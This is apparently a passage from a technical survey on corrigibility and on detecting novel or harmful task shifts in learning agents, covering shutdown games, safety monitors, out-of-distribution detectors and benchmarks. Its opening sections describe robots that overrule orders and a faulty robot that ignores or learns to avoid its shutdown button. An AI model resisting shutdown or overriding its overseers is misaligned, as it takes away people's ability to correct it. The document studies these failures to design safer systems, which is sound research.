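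In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this problem by simulating a robot that infers a person's goal from a series of orders. With a correct model, the best robot does at least as well as one that follows every order, because it can overrule the person's mistakes. But when the model lacked features that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose the puck's agent can stop at 1, 2 or 3 and assumes that the reward is some weight times the distance travelled. A positive weight favours 3 and a negative one favours 1. No weight makes 2 better than both, so the agent will not follow an order to stop at 2, however often the person repeats it.

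Adding irrelevant features instead made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the right model, though it still eventually did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a richer model. This advice conflicts somewhat with Bobu and colleagues' warning, because a richer set of goals makes the robot more likely to follow an unexpected order but less likely to notice that the real goal is missing.

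Milli and colleagues also propose a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out whether it would have followed that order had it been the only one. A robot with all the relevant features should nearly always find that it would have, because some goal in its model will explain almost any single sensible order. If it often wouldn't have, the robot assumes that features are missing and keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. But because the check considers one order at a time, it could miss a goal like the one with the moving cup, where each order makes sense by itself.

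In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that designers shouldn't rely on such inferences for shutdown at all. In one of his examples, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. With probability 0.1, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky action whatever θ is and whatever the person says. In 5% of cases, θ is 1 and the error is present, so the risky action is actually worth −50. Even if every other case were worth the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot may decide whether to obey it, because the faulty robot will judge that continuing is better for either value of θ.

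If the programmers instead make the robot shut down whenever the person orders it to, the person can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and then shutting down any robot that disobeys. But the faulty robot may learn to avoid situations where the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes a correctly programmed robot shut down too. A reward just large enough to make the robot indifferent works only if avoiding the button carries some penalty. Carey also describes a case where the ten-order check fails because the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts the person's orders perfectly and then always performs the bad action. He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify, and that the rest of the robot should have no incentive to remove it.

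The off-switch result assumes a correct model, so it doesn't cover Carey's robots, which have faulty ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left faulty models to future work. But a shutdown button is most useful when something has gone wrong, so a guarantee that depends on a correct model is of limited use. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a related dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The institute objects that an agent that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them. This may be harmless if the agent has learned the right goal, but if that goal was never in its model, the agent can become just as confident in a wrong one.

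Some recent proposals make accepting shutdown part of what the agent wants, so that it doesn't depend on uncertainty about everything else. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts a given goal into one under which the agent accepts shutdown and neither prevents the button from being pressed nor causes it to be pressed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small, fixed set of objectives is enough to guarantee this kind of behaviour in a version of the off-switch game where the person and the robot have different information. However, an agent still has to learn these objectives as intended. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that an agent's incentive to resist being overruled depends on the goal it acquired, which can differ from the one its designers specified because of goal misgeneralisation.

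## Which kind of novelty matters for safe behaviour?

An agent can behave safely on a task outside its training family and do damage on one it trained on. Engineers who mainly want to prevent damage therefore use a third definition of novelty, *harmful shift*, which means the agent's policy does worse after deployment than in training. Whether a shift is harmful depends on the policy as well as the environment. The same slick puck can be harmful for an agent that pushes hard but not for one that pushes gently.

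### Where each definition misleads

Suppose the puck's mark is 2 units away, the track ends at 3.2, and the only penalty is 1 for each puck that falls off the end. In training, 99% of pucks have θ between 0.9 and 1.1, and the other 1% have θ = 1.45. The agent opens with a push of force 2, which suits nearly all of them, and about 1.2% fall off.

| Case | New input? | New task? | Chance of falling off | Harmful shift? |
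|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green paint, θ = 1 | Yes | No | 1% | No |
| Smoother track, θ = 1, noise of 0.1 instead of 0.5 | No | Yes | Almost 0 | No |
| θ = 1.45 | No | No | 27% | Only if such pucks become more common |
| θ = 2 | No | Yes | 95% | Yes |

*SEVI* (2026) describes a real counterpart to the green puck, in which a robot that plugs in USB cables faced unfamiliar objects, new cable configurations and a different visual layout. The distance from the training data, measured in the features of the robot's safety network, rose from about 1.2 to more than 8.5, although the goal and the definition of safety stayed the same.

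Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should look for the model's errors instead of unfamiliar inputs. Their image classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and on 80.4% after a moderate change in brightness. On an equal mix of the two, a perfect novelty detector would reject every altered image and accept every ordinary one. It would catch about 76% of the classifier's errors, but the classifier would have misclassified only about one in five of the rejected images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) likewise describes novelty detection as a rough proxy for errors at best.

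Task novelty has the same weakness. No training puck moved as consistently as one does on the smoother track, so the track is out-of-family, yet the agent does better there than it ever did in training. Each push also provides 1.13 nats of evidence against the family, so the minimum average detection delay at a 1% false alarm rate is only about four pushes, less than half the delay for the slick puck under unit pushes. The strength of the evidence that a task is new therefore doesn't indicate how dangerous the task is.

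The puck with θ = 1.45 is the opposite case, a rare but dangerous task inside the family. Such pucks make up 1% of the training set but account for more than a fifth of the falls. Standard meta-RL maximises the average return over tasks, so it can produce a policy that does poorly on a few difficult ones, as Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) explain in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*. In *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024), a simulated robot that navigated to random goals had an average return of −21.1 with a standard method, but −29.2 on the worst half of the goals, which implies about −13 on the better half. Some of that gap is probably unavoidable, since distant goals take longer to reach.

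A novelty alarm can't solve this problem, because nothing is new. Greenberg and colleagues instead train the agent to maximise its average return over the worst share α of tasks (the *conditional value at risk*), and make it practise difficult tasks more often. This improved results on the worst tasks in several simulated environments and also raised the overall average in some. For the puck, opening with force 1.4 instead of 2 would cut the fall rate at θ = 1.45 from 27% to 1%, but most pucks would then need a second push.

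Harmful shift compares averages, so it can miss an increase in dangerous cases. Suppose that after deployment 98% of pucks have θ near 1 and run on the smoother track, while 2% have θ = 1.45 and run on the old one. The dangerous pucks are now twice as common, but the average fall rate has dropped from 1.2% to about 0.5%, so there is no harmful shift. The measure also compares an agent with its own past performance, so an agent that was poor to begin with can lose little and still be worse than its rivals. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore reports raw scores next to percentage losses.

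The result also depends on what counts as dangerous. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, then changed the box without retraining the arm. They counted a drop as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table. They also replayed each of these episodes to see whether freezing the arm at some earlier step would have prevented the drop.

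| Change | Successes in 100 episodes | Episodes with a dangerous drop | Preventable by freezing the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Box moves at a constant speed | 44 | 68 | 27 |

With the heavy box, 18 episodes failed but 30 included a dangerous drop. So in at least 12 episodes, the robot dropped the box and still completed the task. A monitor that counted only failed tasks would have recorded these as successes.

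### Detecting harm from costs

The fullest account of harmful shift comes from Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. A robot with policy π trains in environments from a distribution D and then works in environments from D′. Each run ends with a cost between 0 and 1, and C_D(π) is the average cost over D. They call D′ out-of-distribution only if

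C_D′(π) > C_D(π).

Nobody knows C_D(π) exactly, because training covers only a finite sample of m environments. Farid and colleagues therefore use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a policy can do in general than it did on its training sample. The designer starts with a probability distribution P₀ over policies, training turns it into another distribution P, and the robot draws one policy from P and keeps it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

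C_D(π) ≤ C_S(π) + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m.

Here C_S(π) is the average cost on the training sample, and D₂ is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far training moved the distribution over policies. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the margin √R is at least 0.033, even if training didn't move the distribution at all.

After deployment, the robot records its average cost over n runs. If this exceeds the bound by τ, the p-value for "no harmful shift" is at most exp(−2nτ²), and the robot raises an alarm when this p-value drops below 0.05. A second version of the detector subtracts a margin for sampling error from the observed cost and checks whether the result exceeds the bound, which guarantees a limit on false alarms. Both versions can also run the test in reverse and declare that performance is no worse than in training. When the evidence supports neither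 conclusion, they report "unknown".

In the grasping experiment, a robot arm learned to lift mugs. Each attempt had a cost of 0 if it succeeded and 1 if it failed, and the bound on the average cost was 0.1. By the formulas above, the p-value version needs five failures in ten attempts to raise the alarm, and the other version needs six. When the researchers swapped the mugs for bowls, both versions raised the alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm. When they spread the mugs over larger areas, the alarm went off once the area was 0.4 metres wide in simulation and 0.5 metres wide on the real arm.

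The other experiment used a drone that picks a flight path through obstacles using a depth image. Its cost increased as it passed closer to an obstacle. Farid and colleagues compared their cost-based detectors with two that use the network's output scores, on simulated courses with four randomly placed obstacles. The drone's cost on these courses was about the same as in training (0.02 lower), yet the two score-based detectors flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the cost-based ones flagged 0.1%. The score-based detectors also flagged small increases in cost more often, so the cost-based ones aren't better in every respect.

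On the real drone, wind from a fan triggered the alarm at the wind's highest speed, about 5 metres per second. Depth images don't show wind, so no detector that relied on them could have found it. Smaller gaps between obstacles did not trigger an alarm within ten flights, because the confidence reached only about 0.81, below the threshold of 0.95.

The robot has to incur costs before this approach can detect anything. Suppose the agent's bound is 0.05 and every puck now has θ = 1.45. With the p-value formula, the alarm takes about 30 pucks, about eight of which fall off. Part of that delay arises because the formula has to work for any cost between 0 and 1. When each cost is exactly 0 or 1, a binomial test can raise the alarm after two falls among the first seven pucks. Graded costs help more, because the drone can learn from near misses, whereas the arm has to fail to lift something.

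Costs must also be measurable. Farid and colleagues assume that the robot's own sensors provide them, which is reasonable for collisions and grasps. That assumption doesn't hold for the hidden mark that moves after deployment, because the agent no longer receives rewards.

### Getting the warning earlier

A detector can predict failures instead of waiting for them to happen. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained a network to predict a drone's crashes from its four most recent depth images. The drone needs half a second to stop, so the network has to predict a collision ten images ahead. In 30 real flights, the network missed no crashes and unnecessarily stopped the drone in three of the 19 flights that would have been safe.

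However, its guaranteed error rates hold only for environments from the training distribution, so they do not apply when the task is new. Rare failures are another problem. In a simple example from the same work, a predictor that minimises total errors never predicts failure once at least 87.5% of runs succeed, so designers have to give missed failures extra weight.

Researchers have developed related tools for monitoring deployed prediction models. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tests continuously for a rise in error without adding false alarms, whereas the robot tests above need a number of runs fixed in advance. It requires correct labels, though they may arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adds a tolerance, testing only for a rise in average loss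 beyond an amount the operator chooses. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) does without labels. Any such method has to infer the errors from something else, and the inference can fail if the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

### Do detectors measure novelty at all?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more basic criticism. Most detectors built on classifiers measure either how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data or how unsure the classifier is about the label, but neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

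A network was trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then shown dogs. A detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training task had never required features that distinguish dogs from cats. Detectors based on uncertainty failed for a different reason. Photographs that contain several objects gave classifiers high uncertainty because more than one label was correct, so familiar photographs of this kind were hard to tell from novel ones (an AUROC of about 0.6). Across 14 models, detectors based on the classifier's outputs missed over 60% of novel images on average when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

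The usual remedies didn't remove the problem. Bayesian methods track uncertainty about a model's weights, but that uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not novel inputs exist. Training a network to be unsure about example outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Li and colleagues conclude that designers have to decide whether a model should flag unfamiliar inputs or handle them.

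Much of this also applies to tasks. The point about uncertainty applies almost unchanged, as we saw with the agent's narrow posterior for the slick puck. The point about features applies to learned task codes, because an encoder trained only on level tracks may give a puck on a slope the same code as an ordinary puck. A detector that measures distances between codes would then miss the difference.

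The criticism is weaker for detectors that predict the next state. A classifier can work without learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat, whereas a dynamics model is trained on the relationship that changes when the dynamics do. Tests of the whole family come even closer to measuring the right thing. Li and colleagues object that a low probability under the training distribution doesn't show that another distribution explains the data better. Universal inference makes that comparison, using an alternative learned from earlier steps. This is possible because one hidden θ governs many transitions, while an image classifier usually has to assess each image separately. But even a perfect test of membership in the family would flag the smoother track.

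### Does distance from the training tasks predict harm?

If more distant tasks always did more damage, distance could stand in for harm. Liu proves a limited result in this direction. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the average return on the training tasks exceeds the expected return on test tasks by at most

[√(2D) + √(2I₁/n) + √(2I₂/n)] / (1 − γ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training distribution over tasks from the test distribution, and n is the number of training tasks. I₁ measures how much the agent's shared parameters depend on the particular tasks it trained on, and the term that contains it shrinks as n grows. I₂ sums how much each adapted policy reflects its own task. This sum grows with n, so the term that contains it remains even with unlimited training tasks.

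The theorem assumes independently drawn tasks, finitely many states and actions, and episodes of fixed length. It concerns averages over training runs and tasks, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular agent on a particular puck.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 1/(1 − γ), and the D term alone reaches that value when D = 0.5. If half the test pucks are new, D is 0.69, and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. If 5% are new, the D term allows a loss of 32% of the maximum return, although replacing 5% of the tasks can't lower the average return by more than 5% of that maximum.

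Liu also splits D into contributions from starting states, transitions and rewards to show which part of the environment is responsible for the gap. This version counts the largest divergence for any state and action once for every step. Suppose training used only θ = 1.5, the new puck has θ = 1.6, and forces stay at or below 1. Each push contributes up to 0.02 nats, so the limit on D reaches 0.5 after 25 pushes, long before the 230 that detection would take on average. The problem is worse for goals, because if rewards are fixed numbers, moving the mark by any amount makes the divergence infinite. Liu notes that these terms can be unbounded.

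More importantly, the theorem limits the loss on tasks close to the training distribution, but it doesn't imply that distant tasks cause any loss. For example, moving to the smoother track adds about 10 nats of distance per push, yet the agent does better there.

### When each signal arrives

The three kinds of novelty produce evidence at different times. The table uses the slick puck in its original paint, and somebody puts it back after each push. The agent's bound on the average cost is again 0.05.

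| Signal | Earliest warning | For the slick puck | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Before the first push | No warning | Anything that doesn't change the image |
| Transitions | After some pushes | About nine pushes of force 1 | New goals, and changes that the agent's actions don't expose |
| Costs | After the consequences | After two pucks have fallen | Rare dangers and harm that nobody measures |

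Transitions can reveal danger in time only if the agent starts gently. At force 1, the slick puck has about a 7% chance of falling off during nine pushes. At force 2, the first push sends it off the end 95% of the time, so the agent usually gets the evidence only as the damage happens. The drone in the wind experiment had a similar problem because it chose its whole flight path from one image. A detector that compared its actual path with the expected one could presumably have detected the wind during the flight.

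The signals miss different things, so there is a good case for combining them, and doing so delays detection only slightly. If nothing has changed, an e-process for each signal has an average of at most 1, and so does the mean of the three. The agent can therefore raise the alarm when this mean reaches 100 and keep the total false alarm rate at or below 1%. If only the transitions provide evidence, their score has to reach 300 instead of 100, which takes an extra 1.1 nats, or about two more pushes for the slick puck.

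A combined alarm doesn't show which signal caused it, though, and each signal needs a different response. An unfamiliar image is weak evidence of danger, so it might only make the agent push more gently. If no task in the family explains the observed transitions, the agent has reason to stop relying on its current estimate of θ. A rise in costs means the policy is already failing, whatever the reason, and somebody should take it out of service or retrain it. *SEVI* combines signals in a similar way, using separate thresholds for predicted risk and for the safety network's uncertainty to decide when a recovery behaviour takes over.

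### What to do after an alarm

Whether the agent should stop, hand over to a person, or continue more cautiously depends on how often the alarm is wrong and how bad a mistake would be. When one puck in a hundred was slick and the agent raised an alarm at a distance of 2, only one alarm in nine was correct. Leaving aside the risk from ordinary pucks, an agent that carries on with force 2 after each alarm will lose about one slick puck for every ten alarms, so stopping for an inspection is worthwhile only if it is less than a tenth as bad as losing a puck. Another push of force 1 is easier than an inspection, has less than a 1% chance of sending a slick puck off the end, and provides more evidence.

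False alarms can make a monitor useless. Haider and colleagues tested three detectors on their robot arm and counted an alarm as timely if it left enough time to prevent the drop by freezing the arm. PEDM, the ensemble that predicts next states, did best. Averaged across the five changes, it gave a timely warning for 65% of preventable drops but also went off in 81% of the cases without a preventable drop. An operator who froze the arm at every alarm would have stopped most of the harmless episodes and still had some dangerous drops. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but would also delay or lose warnings.

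Stopping isn't always safe, either. Freezing the arm would have prevented all 30 drops of the heavy box but only 27 of the 68 drops of the moving box, presumably because that box kept moving without the arm's help. On the sloping track, a puck at the 2 mark drifts half a unit further at every step, so if the agent does nothing, the puck passes the end of the track on the third step. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that should land when its vision becomes unreliable, but not on a busy road. The choice is easier for a household robot, which can refuse to pick up an object it doesn't recognise.

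A fallback usually relies on its own assumptions, which a new task may also break. Gentle pushes work well for a slick puck but won't stop a puck from drifting down a slope. Handing over control works only if a person is available and has enough time to act. In the robot-arm tests, the last chance to prevent a drop came, on average, between 10 and 20 steps before the drop. Designers therefore also need to test the fallback on tasks outside the training family, including ones where doing nothing is dangerous.

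## How can the detection of new tasks be benchmarked?

A benchmark for novelty detectors needs episodes where the detector should raise an alarm and episodes where it should not. Researchers have designed many kinds of fault for the first set, but they have usually filled the second with runs of a single normal environment. These benchmarks therefore don't measure a detector's false alarms on other tasks from the training family.

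### From changed gravity to injected faults

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro built one of the first benchmarks of this kind in 2021. They changed physical parameters, such as gravity, in environments with numerical observations, and corrupted the images in environments with visual ones. Danesh and Fern's benchmark, from the same year, focused on changes in dynamics. In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues added noise correlated over time, which can't be detected from any single step. OOD-RL-Bench followed in July 2026, with a common interface for adding new faults and detectors.

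None of these benchmarks specifies a training family. The closest precedent is the GalilAI experiments, which checked for false alarms at several values of the factor varied during training. LUMA's tests on curves also used unseen members of the family as normal cases, but involved no agent.

### A clean twin for every run

A detector's score can rise during an episode even if nothing is wrong. Suppose an agent pushes an ordinary puck forward 30 times with force 1, nobody puts it back, and a detector uses the puck's position as its score. If a benchmark labels the last 20 steps abnormal and compares them with the first 10, the detector gets an AUROC of almost 1 even though nothing abnormal happened.

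To prevent this, Mittag and colleagues pair every faulty run in OOD-RL-Bench with a clean twin that has the same random seed. They compare the detector's score at each step after the fault with its score at the same step of the twin, so any trend the two runs share cancels out. If the fault only corrupts readings, the twin is the original recording. If the fault changes the environment, they run the agent a second time without it. The two runs can then drift apart, so the comparison includes the fault's later consequences as well as the fault itself.

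One detector measures how quickly similar stretches of a trajectory diverge. Its average AUROC was 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared late steps with early ones in the same episode, but only 0.54, close to guessing, against the clean twins. In a null test, they labelled the later part of unperturbed runs as abnormal, and the detector still scored 0.81, so most of its apparent success came from the passage of time. PEDM, the ensemble that predicts next states, dropped much less with the switch to clean twins, from 0.935 to 0.874.

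A simpler correction would subtract whatever a detector gains on unperturbed runs. Mittag and colleagues report it as a diagnostic, but it can overcorrect. PEDM's raw score was already near the maximum of 1, so the fault could add little to the trend's effect. PEDM scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on the null test, and subtracting the excess over 0.5 would leave it with less than 0.80.

In their November study, Mittag and colleagues found that eight of 15 detectors could tell late steps from early ones in unperturbed runs. To check that the twins don't remove real evidence, they also randomly swapped the labels of faulty runs and their twins in blocks of 25 steps. All 15 detectors did significantly better with the true labels than with the swapped ones.

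The November study also fixed the severity levels of each fault before testing any detector. Choosing severities after seeing the results can favour one method, even unintentionally. Mittag and colleagues ran a pilot agent at many severities and measured how much each fault changed the data, for example how far the states moved from those of the clean twin. They then chose five levels, at roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the fault's largest possible effect in that environment.

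Of 54 combinations of fault and environment, 15 failed this screening, for reasons that included a higher severity having a smaller effect or making the simulator unstable. Only four faults passed in all six environments, so the main ranking excludes scaled dynamics, the closest match to the slick puck. Mittag and colleagues had originally required six common faults, but lowered the minimum to four after the screening and before testing any detector. The severity levels aren't comparable between faults, since 40% of the largest possible sensor noise may be much easier to detect than 40% of the largest change in dynamics.

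Each environment had ten separately trained agents, and each agent counts as one observation in the statistics because episodes from the same agent aren't independent. In a pilot with one agent and no twins, detectors that used the agent's actions had an AUROC about 0.09 higher than detectors that didn't. The stricter method, with twins and ten agents, changed that conclusion by reducing the gain to 0.010.

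### Why AUROC and delay can disagree

AUROC compares all abnormal scores with all normal ones, whereas detection delay depends only on when a score first crosses the threshold, so a detector with a lower AUROC can raise the alarm sooner. Suppose detector A scores one in five pushes of a new puck above every normal push, and scores the rest no differently from normal pushes. Its AUROC is only 0.6, but it raises the alarm after five pushes on average. Detector B scores every push of the new puck higher by 1.5 standard deviations of the normal scores. Its AUROC is 0.86, but with a threshold that only one normal push in a thousand exceeds, it takes about 18 pushes on average.

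PEDM's late alarms in the July study are a real example. PEDM had the best average AUROC over the nine faults but also the longest average delay, at 272 of a possible 334 steps. In November, with a less strict threshold and a different mix of faults and environments, its average delay was only 12.5 steps.

A short delay can mislead too, because a detector that raises many false alarms will soon raise one after the fault. For the fault tied to the main engine, the fastest detector in the July study took 146 steps and had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In the November study, nearly all the detectors raised alarms on about 5% of normal steps. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of 19 steps, not much longer than PEDM's. This comparison is rough because real false alarms tend to come in clusters.

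In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA announced SAIL-ON, a programme to develop agents that can cope with unexpected changes. It used a stricter rule, counting a trial as correctly detected only if the agent raised no alarm before the novelty appeared and at least one afterwards. If the change comes at step 30, the random 5% alarm stays silent beforehand in only 21% of trials, so it cannot score higher than that, however short its delay. This measure is more useful than delay alone for a safety monitor, because operators may stop responding after a few false alarms.

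### A rule that changes partway through

These benchmarks score a detector on data that another policy collected, but in AutumnBench (Warrier et al., first posted 2025; revised version at ICML 2026) the player also collects the data. Players explore a world freely, then report when one of its rules changes. In separate tasks, they predict a hidden part of the grid or reach a target arrangement. The new rule takes effect only once a certain condition is met, so its timing depends on what the player does.

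Warrier and colleagues define the time of the change, t*, as the first step at which the observations would have been impossible in the original world. A report at t* or one step earlier scores 1, and any earlier report scores 0. A later report at time t scores

1.377 / (1 − (t/t*) exp(−t/t*)) − 1.178.

If the change happens at step 20, reporting step 21 lowers the score by almost nothing, and reporting step 40 gives a score of 0.71. The score never falls below about 0.20, however late the reported step is.

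Low scores are hard to interpret because a player can earn them without understanding anything. A player that chose its actions at random triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time, averaged over the 43 worlds. If it waited for 1,000 steps and reported the last one, it would score at least 16%.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human benchmark was 90.2% across all three tasks. The best of the five models, o3, reached 27.5%. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 39.9%, but the gain was uneven:

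| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Reaching a target arrangement | 55.8% |
| Predicting a hidden part of the grid | 44.2% |
| Detecting a change | 19.8% |

Change detection was Opus 4.6's weakest task. Its score was only slightly above what waiting and reporting the last step would guarantee. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the newest models, so current ones may do better.

Exploration explains part of the gap between people and the original five models. Each world's program contains rules that apply only under certain conditions. People triggered 92.5% of these rules while exploring, while the models triggered between 69% and 83%. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more of the rules, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's was not statistically significant. A player that has never seen a rule operate can't notice that it has changed.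 But knowing the rules isn't enough, because a program with complete access to each world's true rules still did significantly worse than people on all three tasks. Warrier and colleagues conclude that models also need to improve at inference under uncertainty and long-range reasoning.

AutumnBench measures detection time from t*, when the change first shows in the observations, so it doesn't penalise players for missing a change that their actions haven't yet exposed. OOD-RL-Bench measures it from the fault itself. But AutumnBench's definition of t* works only for changes that produce something previously impossible. Under Gaussian noise no slide of the puck is impossible, so the switch to a slick puck would have no t*. AutumnBench therefore tests whether a player recognises a broken rule, but not how the player weighs evidence that builds up gradually.

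### Language-model agents after a hidden change

*AdaExploreBench* (2026) measures how language-model agents perform after a hidden rule changes, instead of asking them to report the change. The six models that did better than chance lost an average of 26.9 points as soon as the rule changed, and by the end of the episode they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. Models recognised the change more often when they repeated earlier tests (a correlation of 0.37 within models), much as people repeated actions after a reset in AutumnBench. The new rules came from the same family as the old ones, so the benchmark tests adaptation to a familiar kind of change. The paper leaves changes between families to future work.

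Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents several tools that could do the same job and silently changed which ones were reliable. Ye compared each changed session with an unchanged branch, which serves the same purpose as a clean twin. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. Less capable models often left out the reliable tools altogether. Frontier models kept using them alongside the unreliable ones. Using both keeps an agent's options open, but it doesn't show whether the agent noticed the change.

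*EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that writes down rules about its world, tests them, and discards those that fail. In one run, an experiment supported the rule that a door opens when the agent is holding the blue key. Later in the same episode, the rule failed because it ignored the state of the door, and the agent dropped it within three decisions. When the hidden rule switched partway through a series of episodes, this agent at first did no better than the comparison agent. It did better only after adopting a replacement rule, so detecting that an old rule has failed brings little benefit until the agent finds a new one.

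A benchmark needs noise to distinguish a detector that waits for confirmation from one that acts on a single observation. The agent in *EvoBelief* normally waits for a second, independent confirmation before it acts on a rule, but removing this requirement made almost no difference. The worlds were deterministic, so a single observation was usually enough.

Unlike in reinforcement learning, nobody can list all the tasks a large language model was trained on, so these tests can't show whether a hidden rule is new to it. A designer could instead create a family of tasks within the session, by letting the model handle many pucks before presenting one that may lie outside their range. Alarms could then be judged against what the model had seen in that session, though its earlier training would still affect how it generalised.

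### Building a benchmark around the family

A benchmark for task novelty could combine the strengths of these designs, but its designers would first have to define the family of training tasks by publishing which factors vary, over what ranges and how often, and which stay constant. CARL, a suite that Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues introduced in 2021, already provides much of what this requires. It adds adjustable features, such as gravity or the length of the pole, to familiar environments, and researchers choose which ones vary. They use it to measure how well agents perform across these settings, so alarms for new tasks would have to be added.

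The normal cases would be unseen tasks from the family, including rare ones and ones near its edges. The benchmark should report the highest false-alarm rate for any single task as well as the average, because the average can be low even when tasks near the edges often trigger false alarms.

Tasks from the training family with a changed appearance would serve as controls. They look new but behave like training tasks, so a detector meant to find new tasks should not flag them. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) already makes this kind of change in ten of its 20 text games with hidden rules, where the visible situation changes between episodes but the core rule stays the same. The benchmark measures whether agents carry over what they have learned, but the same change would expose a detector that responds only to appearance.

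The novel cases should cover every grade of task novelty, as well as new goals. Each grade needs several distances from the family, and these should be comparable between grades, which the severity levels in the November study were not. One way to achieve this is to measure distance as evidence per step against the nearest member of the family. When the agent alternates pushes of force 1 and −1, the following changes to the puck are equally hard to detect:

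| Evidence per push (nats) | Minimum average delay at 1% false alarms | θ beyond its range, level track | Slope added, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 230 pushes | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.125 | 37 pushes | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 pushes | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 pushes | 2.5 | 1 |

Tasks in the same row provide the same amount of evidence, so if a detector finds the slick pucks sooner than the slopes, the difference comes from the detector. For a complex simulator, designers could estimate these distances with a reference test that is given the true rules of every task. No entrant could have this information, so the distances wouldn't favour any of them.

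Each novel task would then carry two labels. The first is whether the agent's own behaviour produces enough evidence to detect the task within the episode. If it doesn't, a missed alarm is not evidence about the detector's quality. The second is whether the agent does worse on the task than on unseen tasks from the training family. Both labels depend on the agent's policy as well as the task, so designers would have to work them out again for each agent.

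The clean twin also needs to change. OOD-RL-Bench runs it in the one normal environment, but a family has many normal environments, and the choice of environment can greatly affect the result. Suppose a detector learned from the puck with θ = 1 and scores each puck by how far its average slide over 20 pushes of force 1 is from 1 unit. For a new puck with θ = 1.6, the detector's AUROC is almost 1 against the original puck, 0.95 against random members of the family, and 0.74 against the nearest member, which has θ = 1.5. Only the comparison with the nearest member shows how well the detector can locate the edge of the family. The benchmark should therefore report results for both random members and the nearest one.

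Changes of goal should be treated separately because many detectors don't receive rewards. When Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards, the scores of all 15 detectors in the November study stayed exactly the same. A version of one detector that did receive rewards detected the change, with its AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew. A benchmark should therefore state which signals each detector receives, and give at least some detectors rewards or human corrections.

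Finally, some of the novel tasks should stay secret. Mittag and colleagues warn that developers can tune detectors to a public set of faults, and recommend testing on kinds of fault that the developers haven't seen. SAIL-ON followed this principle by having separate teams create the novelties.

### The design applied to the puck

Suppose training uses level tracks with θ spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, and a hidden mark that is always 2 units away. In each test episode, the agent makes 20 practice pushes of force 1, with somebody returning the puck after each one. It then estimates θ, choosing the best value within the family, and makes one push aimed at the mark. On a training puck, the noise makes this final push miss by about 0.5 units. The designers decide in advance that a typical miss above 0.7 counts as harmful. (The typical miss here is the root mean square, and it ignores errors in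 estimating θ.)

| Test task | Minimum average delay at 1% false alarms | Detectable in 20 pushes? | Typical miss | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 2 | 9.2 pushes | Yes | 0.83 | Yes |
| θ = 1.6 | 230 pushes | No | 0.52 | No |
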